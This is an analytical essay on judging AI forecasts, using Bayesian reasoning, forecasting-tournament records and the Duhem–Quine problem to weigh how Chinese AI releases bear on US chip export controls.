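A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities they assign, so that events they put at 10% happen about 10% of the time. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred independent events, about ten will happen, and anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable. A critic could accurately list those ten as failures, but readers couldn't tell from the list whether it came from a hundred forecasts, which would be a fine record, or from twelve, which would be a terrible one. The list of failed predictions about China on LessWrong also doesn't show how many forecasts it was drawn from.

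The State of AI Report, an annual review whose staff grade their own predictions, provides a fuller record. Of 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 partly did and 20 failed. Quoting only the hits or only the misses would misrepresent the staff's forecasting ability. The staff argue that their 53% hit rate shouldn't be compared to a coin flip, because most of the predictions concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is reasonable, but it also means that readers can't judge whether the staff were overconfident without knowing the probability attached to each prediction.

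### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides those probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

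Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column below is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

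| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If they all had one cause, they would favour it by closer to 3 to 1. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because better language models raised scores on all four. On the olympiad question, the Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95 make the groups look almost equally wrong, while the logarithmic scores preserve the 3.7 to 1 ratio between the probabilities they gave. But when both sides in a dispute find an event as unlikely as these groups did, they should also consider that a view neither holds may be right.

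Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, although anyone who looked only at these four would conclude that the experts were better forecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. But a real difference could have gone undetected in such a small set. With 38 questions and the same noise per question as in Liptay and colleagues' set, only gaps about six times as large, or 0.024 in the Brier score, would be detectable.

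Forecasts about climate technology erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

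Individual participants clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not clearly beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not outperform the trend rule.

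The institute also found that participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various risks of catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side's views. By Bayes' rule, a benchmark result can shift the argument about long-run risk only if the two camps gave that result different probabilities. Likewise, a surprising score from a Chinese model next spring is weak evidence about who will lead in 2035 unless people who disagree about 2035 also disagreed about the score beforehand.

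### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some experts may therefore have been right even when the median forecast was wrong.

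In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.) A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but ability may have risen less than the score did.

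Respondents to the spring 2026 survey forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The horizon is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Doubling every four months from 1.5 hours would have taken the horizon to a little over six hours by the end of December, close to Todd's forecast of six.

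The institute could also see how far people had moved, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. It asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Such modest movement isn't evidence of stubbornness, because benchmark scores are weak evidence of how deeply AI will have changed society in 14 years. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in the 2022 tournament, also moved about twice as far as the experts.

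### When the errors all point one way

A run of errors in one direction can reveal a bias that no single miss would. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each outcome is as likely to land above the median as below it. The chance of eight independent outcomes in a row landing above their medians would then be 1 in 256, even if each fell well inside the forecaster's stated range. After such a run, the forecaster should raise the next forecast. Otherwise they can predict the direction of their own next correction, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

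Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He called that estimate "woefully off" after OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though the solution has yet to be formally validated. Taken alone, the estimate isn't so bad, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. It looks worse alongside his forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, because the score was already 94% in September.

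*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar run of misses in contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

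Other forecasters have erred the other way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents were hardly typical, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people who expected advanced AI fairly soon. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than benchmark-based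 forecasts imply. The direction of the error thus depends on who was forecasting and what they were forecasting.

In a dispute about a rival, it also matters whether the question is about the rival's level or its gap with the leader. Someone who underestimates American and Chinese progress equally can still get the gap right. The history of low forecasts is therefore a reason to raise the probability that a Chinese AI model will score 160 by March 2027, but it gives little reason to expect China to be any closer to the frontier when one does.

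## Wrong prediction or wrong model: finding the assumption that failed

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much confidence to lose after a miss. But a forecast about a rival usually rests on several beliefs, and it is often unclear which of them to doubt. People who expected export controls to hold Chinese AI back believed that training compute limits how capable an AI model can be, and that the controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, at least one of those beliefs looked doubtful. Which one a government gives up matters for policy, because if it gives up the first it should drop the chip controls, and if it gives up the second it should hire more inspectors to enforce them.

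### A miss refutes only the combination

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on a theory of the instruments and on many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to everything people believe, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

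A prediction can also come true because an assumption is false, as *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* warns. Suppose someone forecasts that chip controls will slow Chinese releases, and assumes that nothing else will. If releases slow only because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, the forecast is correct but provides no evidence that chip controls slow releases.

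*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that a prediction tests a theory less the further it is from the theory's core. A forecast about the rental price of chips in Malaysia is a reasonable test of whether the controls work, but it is far from the claim that compute limits capability. A forecast about an AI model trained on a known number of chips is much closer to that claim.

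People often don't notice the assumptions they make. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* describes an experiment by Starns and colleagues, who gave memory researchers data with the key variables hidden and asked them to infer those variables by their usual methods. Only slightly more than half reliably got them right, although they all had the same data.

### An engineer and an official

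Let H be the belief that compute limits capability, and A the auxiliary assumption that the controls limit the rival's compute. If both are true, there is a 5% chance that a Chinese AI model will come close to the frontier in a given period. If either is false, the chance is 50%. (All figures in this example are illustrative.)

An engineer who has trained large AI models is 80% sure of H. She has heard about smuggled chips, so she gives A only 60%. Treating the two as independent, she puts 48% on both being true, 32% on H alone, 12% on A alone and 8% on neither.

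Then the Chinese AI model appears. She multiplies the 48% by 0.05 and the other three figures by 0.5, which gives 2.4, 16, 6 and 4, for a total of 28.4. The cases in which H is true add up to 18.4, so she is now about 65% sure of H. Those in which A is true add up to 8.4, so her confidence in A falls to about 30%.

An official who has spent years enforcing the controls is 90% sure of A. He has seen clever programmers do a lot with modest hardware, so he gives H only 40%. After the same calculation, his belief in H falls to about 11%, but his belief in A falls only to about 85%.

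| | Engineer | Official |
|---|---|---|
| H, before and after the surprise | 80%, then 65% | 40%, then 11% |
| A, before and after the surprise | 60%, then 30% | 90%, then 85% |
| H, if an audit then shows that A is true | 29% | 6% |
| H, if an audit then shows that A is false | 80% | 40% |

Neither has made a mistake. They saw the same event and agreed on how likely it was under every combination of H and A. Yet the engineer concludes that the chips got through, and the official concludes that chips matter less than people think.

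They even disagree about how strongly the event counts against H. The engineer gave the surprise a 50% chance if H was false and a 23% chance if H was true, because the controls might well have been leaking. That is about 2 to 1 against H. The official thought leaks unlikely, so his ratio is about 5 to 1. So the likelihood ratio for H depends on what each of them believes about A, and they can't agree on it by looking at the Chinese AI model alone.

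They would learn more from an audit of China's chips. If it showed that China was short of compute, the engineer's belief in H would drop from 65% to 29%. If it showed that China had plenty, both people's beliefs in H would return to their starting levels, because in this example a surprise is equally likely with or without H once the controls have failed. They still wouldn't fully agree after the audit, because they started with different beliefs about H.

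In the real dispute, the two beliefs are probably not independent. If compute is decisive, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, so someone who is very sure of H should be somewhat less sure of A.

### How philosophers divide the blame

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this reasoning to a historical case. In the 1850s the astronomer John Couch Adams found an error in the accepted calculation of the moon's slow acceleration, and his corrected figure explained only about half of the observed acceleration. The calculation relied on Newton's theory and on the assumption that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 90% and the tidal assumption 60%. He argued that no serious rival to Newton's theory predicted the observed figure, so the observation would have been very improbable if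 Newton was wrong and tidal friction was negligible. In his calculation, the probability of Newton's theory stays close to 90% and that of the tidal assumption drops below 1%. Astronomers eventually attributed the discrepancy largely to the tides.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, thought in 2001 that such calculations run two effects together. An observation can count against H because it refutes the combination of H and A, or because it bears on H in some other way. For the refutation alone, he derived this formula:

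P(H, given that H and A are not both true) = P(H) × (1 − P(A if H)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A if H))

The formula gives 62% with the engineer's figures and 6% with the official's. Both are a little lower than before because the formula assumes the combination could not have produced the surprise, whereas the example gave it a 5% chance of doing so. The formula also shows that belief in H falls further when someone was surer of the accompanying assumption, which is why the official's falls so much.

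Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that observations usually bear on a hypothesis in other ways too, not only by refuting such a combination. In the example, suppose some people who reject H had argued all along that better algorithms would let China catch up, so that the surprise had a 90% chance if H is false. The engineer's belief in H would then fall to 51% instead of 65%.

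Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, applies the same mathematics to the psychology of belief. People often hold on to beliefs after seeing evidence against them, and psychologists tend to attribute this to mental shortcuts or wishful thinking. Gershman argues that purely rational reasoning can have the same result when auxiliary hypotheses can take some of the blame. *When Rituals Fail* gives the example of a rainmaking ceremony that brings no rain. The participants may decide that somebody in the community broke a taboo. If they were very sure of the ritual and much less sure that everybody had kept the taboos, Bayes' rule leads them to blame a broken taboo.

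So a forecaster who blames an assumption after a miss isn't necessarily being evasive. But Gershman's argument applies equally well to belief in rainmaking, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily. It shows that someone with certain priors may keep a belief, but not whether those priors were reasonable. A forecaster can also decide after a miss that they were never very sure of the assumption.

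### Whether the repair predicts anything new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test in 1970 that doesn't require knowing the forecaster's priors. He divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they may change when a prediction fails. He called a change progressive if it leads to a new prediction that is later confirmed, and degenerating if it only accounts for the miss. In a dispute over forecasts, a degenerating change is an ad hoc rescue, in which someone adds an assumption after a miss only to save the model and makes no new checkable forecast.

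Astronomers twice tried to explain an unexpected orbit by proposing an unknown planet, and were right only the first time. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier suggested another unknown body, close to the sun. That proposal could also be tested, but astronomers never found the planet, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

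Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably stay with a research programme that was doing badly, because it might recover, and he set no deadline for the recovery. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. Forecasters who repair a model of a rival's progress can easily avoid this problem by giving a date by which the new prediction should come true.

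### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

V3 and R1 surprised some people more than others. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in November 2024 that he had assumed the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in the past six months. On 8 December, before DeepSeek released V3, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024) cited experts who already considered the leading Chinese AI models on a par with American ones. Even China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their own developers' success, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Investors panicked, and R1 wiped $1 trillion off American markets, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. A 5% chance may describe what many investors expected, but it is too low for people who had been testing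 Chinese AI models that autumn.

Much of the surprise came from the reported cost of about $5.6 million. In their technical report on V3, DeepSeek's researchers counted 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. They used 2,048 chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. The researchers said the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the purchase of the chips, salaries, and the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

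The figure is therefore the price of one successful run. It is some evidence about H, because it shows how little compute a good final run could need by late 2024, but almost none about A, because it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek owned.

Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run was fairly close to what one should have expected. He put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars and thought the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, if an American company had spent $30 million on a run (an illustrative figure), a company starting ten months later would have needed a little over $9 million for the same result. On this view, $5.6 million is cheap but not revolutionary. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wants strict export controls, so his comparison deserves some caution,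 but it can be checked against the published prices and scores of other AI models.

### Failed, full of gaps, or too early

People who agreed on the facts about V3 and R1 still read them in three ways.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the export controls had been a failure. He thought they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop their own chips. Nvidia was also losing sales because of the controls. Others call the controls a failure because Chinese researchers have learned to do more with less. If China makes its own chips, A is false but H may still be true, whereas H is in doubt if Chinese researchers no longer need as many chips.

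Huang's version implies that Chinese companies will soon train their best AI models on Chinese chips, which can be checked. By mid-2026 they had made little progress. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, practitioners at that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Companies still trained frontier AI models largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. The other version, that ingenuity can replace chips, implies that Chinese companies would keep pace even if the controls worked properly. Nobody could test that while the companies could still use so many foreign chips.

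The second reading is that H is true but the controls had gaps. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the American limits of 2022, and Washington did not ban its sale to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could buy the chips for V3 legally. After the ban, Chinese companies found other ways to get compute. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes how many turned to renting it from data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia.

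This reading implied that people would find a lot of compute that the controls were supposed to have blocked, and they did. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China since April of that year. In The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, the investment firm Natixis cites an estimate that compute rented overseas made up 23% of China's total in 2026. By Lakatos's standard, this reading is a respectable repair because it led people to look for something that turned out to be there. It also implied that Chinese progress would slow once Washington closed the gaps in the controls.

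The third reading is that the controls had not yet taken effect. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued in January 2025 that companies use chips for years after buying them, so DeepSeek's success with older chips was weak evidence of how it would manage once American companies had moved on to much larger clusters. This view has some support from DeepSeek's founder, Liang, who had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

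People who held this view expected shortages to appear first in running AI models for large numbers of users, and later in training. Mint's article supports the first part. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company publicly acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a new model to avoid similar trouble. The evidence for the second part is weaker. If chips were gradually becoming decisive, the lag should have grown, but Epoch's averages to May 2026 show no clear widening. Supporters could answer that rented chips had made up for the shortage, but that would mean adopting the second reading. They could also say "not yet", but because a person can say that every year, it can easily become an ad hoc rescue.

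### The reports of November 2026

In November 2026 the US government tried to close the largest gap. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, operators of data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more compute than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply, a little over a third of the number in the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. If H is true and the rule works, Chinese progress should slow, and within days there were reports that it had.

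On 27 November, Tom's Hardware gathered several reports that Z.ai had postponed a release, that Asian data centres had spare compute, that an Epoch study put a Chinese AI model six to seven months behind, and that the lag might grow to nine months. The original sources are less dramatic than the Tom's Hardware account.

Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and had not done so. The Business Times carries the full story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of Reuters' anonymous sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and mentioned the new rule only as something that could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, instead blamed reduced access to chips. The rule can hardly have caused Z.ai to miss a November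 release. It took effect on 19 November, and training a model with about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes much longer than the eleven days left in the month.

The rule also had not yet cut off companies that were already renting. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. Some effects came sooner because people prepare for a rule before it applies to them. Moonshot, for example, reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

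*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story on spare compute published in The Business Times, relies mainly on Ronit Jain, whose start-up is building an exchange for AI compute. His index showed that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. Jain said prices were already falling in October, before Washington announced the rule. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were pulling out, but the rule can't explain a decline that began before it was announced.

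In the Epoch study *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity level of the best closed AI models from six to seven months earlier. This is a narrower comparison than one between China and America. Epoch had published the study by 11 November, more than a week before the rule took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring the rule's effect but not as evidence that the rule had an effect.

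Tom's Hardware gives no source for the nine-month figure. It starts from an estimate of three to six months for open-weight AI models, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in September. It then says the gap would grow to nine months if the defences against distillation slowed Chinese companies further. The figure is therefore a conditional forecast, though it looks like a measurement in headlines.

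A nine-month lag would not have been new. In the June Hindustan Times article, the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle puts Chinese AI models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. In May, CAISI had reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Comparing a public-test figure from before the rule with a private-test figure from after it would make the lag appear to have roughly doubled, even if the actual lag had not changed.

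### Two measures at once, and a revised index

Even a real slowdown would be hard to attribute, because the chip rule coincided with the campaign against distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist quoted by The Straits Times, called the two measures together a "total lockdown" in the short term. If Chinese releases would have been about as likely to be delayed with the distillation defences alone, the likelihood ratio for H is close to 1, and the delays should barely change anyone's belief in H.

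Sources disagree about how much the defences matter. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, argued that the ability of Chinese companies to keep up is "really not a distillation story." If that is right, blocking distillation should slow them little, and a long delay would suggest that compute was the cause. Reuters' sources disagree, and one added that Moonshot has started distilling from Google's and Meta's AI models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

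The scores moved for other reasons too. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in the weeks before, and Chinese AI models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, including one that measures how often an AI model invents facts. The frontier had also jumped. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, higher than an earlier trend would have predicted.

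A new American record immediately widens the gap in points, but it doesn't lengthen the lag in months, because the date on which the frontier first reached the level of the best Chinese model stays the same. Tom's Hardware confuses the two measures when it assumes that Fable 5.2 has probably lengthened the lag of six to seven months. A three-month delay in the next Chinese flagship would by itself lengthen a six-month lag to nine, and a strong release would then shorten it again.

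Weeks before these reports, other news had suggested the opposite. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence announced a record-low gap of 3%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying LiveBench scores, which were 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. A commentator could have called the controls useless in October and devastating in November without learning anything about H or A.

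### What 2027 could show

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA how he would tell the two causes apart. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, so he expects defences against it to slow intermediate releases first. Limits on compute should mostly affect pretraining, the large initial run behind a new flagship. But the two are becoming harder to distinguish because post-training is using more compute. Qian cites an estimate that it will use 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. If Chinese companies make the same shift, a chip shortage will slow their intermediate releases too.

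It may be more useful to compare companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Anthropic named both Moonshot and Z.ai as distillers, so the defences should affect them in similar ways. If H is true and the rule is enforced, Moonshot should fall further behind its usual schedule than Z.ai does. If distillation was the main problem, both should fall behind by about the same amount. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would be due around January 2027. One of Reuters' sources expects it around the middle of 2027.

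The comparison is imperfect because Z.ai also expects delays from the chip rule and two companies are a very small sample. Z.ai may also have found a way around part of the shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing AI model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, it would count somewhat against H, at least against the version in which a company needs much more compute to make much better models.

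If K4 arrived on time, that would not refute H either. Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out, and officials may grant licences to some of the operators abroad. Chan's preferred test is how well Chinese AI models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. Outsiders could then estimate the compute from the number and type of chips, without guessing how much came from elsewhere.

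### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Historians eventually got to read the Soviet files on the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might just possibly have a bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949. CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 in an estimate dated 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test.

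American experts had disagreed for years, mostly about the auxiliary assumptions. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the American bomb project from Washington, wrote in 1944 that a nation with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said it could take as many as twenty. They agreed on the physics, but Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it.

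The test showed only that the predicted date was wrong. The Soviets could have had more uranium than the Americans thought, better scientists, help from spies, or all of these. The British physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in January 1950 that he had passed secrets of the bomb to Moscow, which quickly settled whether spies had helped. The other questions weren't settled until the Soviet Union collapsed and its records and veterans became accessible.

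In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway found that uranium had been the bottleneck early on, so the belief that uranium sets the pace was largely right. The assumption about supply was wrong, because Soviet search teams had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and mines in Eastern Europe later provided much more. The estimators had also assumed that Soviet scientists would have to work out the design themselves, but the 1949 bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb that Fuchs had described. Holloway judged that without the spying, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, espionage accounts for about two years of the forecast's error of almost four years.

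The Soviet case is most like the chip case if the chip controls had gaps. A scarce input did limit the Soviets, but the Americans misjudged how much of it they could get. Still, it would have been a mistake to blame the whole miss on stolen secrets and captured ore, because Soviet physicists had also been working on their own design. When they tested it in 1951, it weighed about half as much as their copy of the American bomb and was nearly twice as powerful.

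## Why both sides read the same event as support

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, wrote that evening that the news might persuade Washington to relax its controls on American AI models so that their makers could stay ahead, and that it might also encourage people who want to cripple China's AI industry. People on opposing sides often come away from such an event more certain of what they already believed, some with good reason.

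### Before and after 16 July

A week earlier the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese companies were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) had also called the shortage of compute a huge handicap. Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in the previous year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

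Few people had given dates. Gordon reported that unnamed analysts had expected no Chinese AI model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. Ten days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese AI model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Strictly speaking, an early arrival can't contradict Musk's forecast, because "by" sets only a latest date.

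Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that the conventional wisdom had put China six to eight months behind, and that the gap had now closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The summary above Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports analysts as saying that K3 could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'". This describes how soon the gap could narrow, whereas Fedasiuk was describing how far behind China still was.

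### What K3 could and could not do

In its announcement, Moonshot claimed less for K3 than Axios did. The company wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking or biology.

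| Test | Kimi K3 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| GDPval-AA, knowledge work | 1,668 | 1,760 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 39% | close to 90% (the best) |
| Simulated network attack, average progress | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| ECI (unofficial for K3) | 155.5 | 160 (Fable 5) |

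Axios relied on Arena, where visitors had voted K3 first for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. The Decoder reported that ranking alongside K3's poor result on Epoch's hardest mathematics problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its overall index, with 57 points, and judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* says in a single sentence that China has caught up to the United States and that Anthropic and OpenAI remain slightly ahead.

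The hacking results come from a joint test by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to attack from start to finish. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

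The testers also asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never reached the most serious level, where the attacker can run any code. After 41 failures, K3's true success rate is probably below 7%, so luck cannot explain the gap between K3 and the American average of 20.

However, K3 may be unusually weak at hacking. In his review *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a hypothesis that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable's outputs. Fable refuses hacking tasks, so K3 would have had few examples of hacking to copy. If so, the joint test overstates how far behind K3 is in general, much as Arena understates it.

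### A surprise, or a departure from the trend?

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called K3 very good but "roughly where I would expect on the curve". Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind the frontier, and his median guess was six. Reporters and investors were astonished by the same model because they had started with different expectations.

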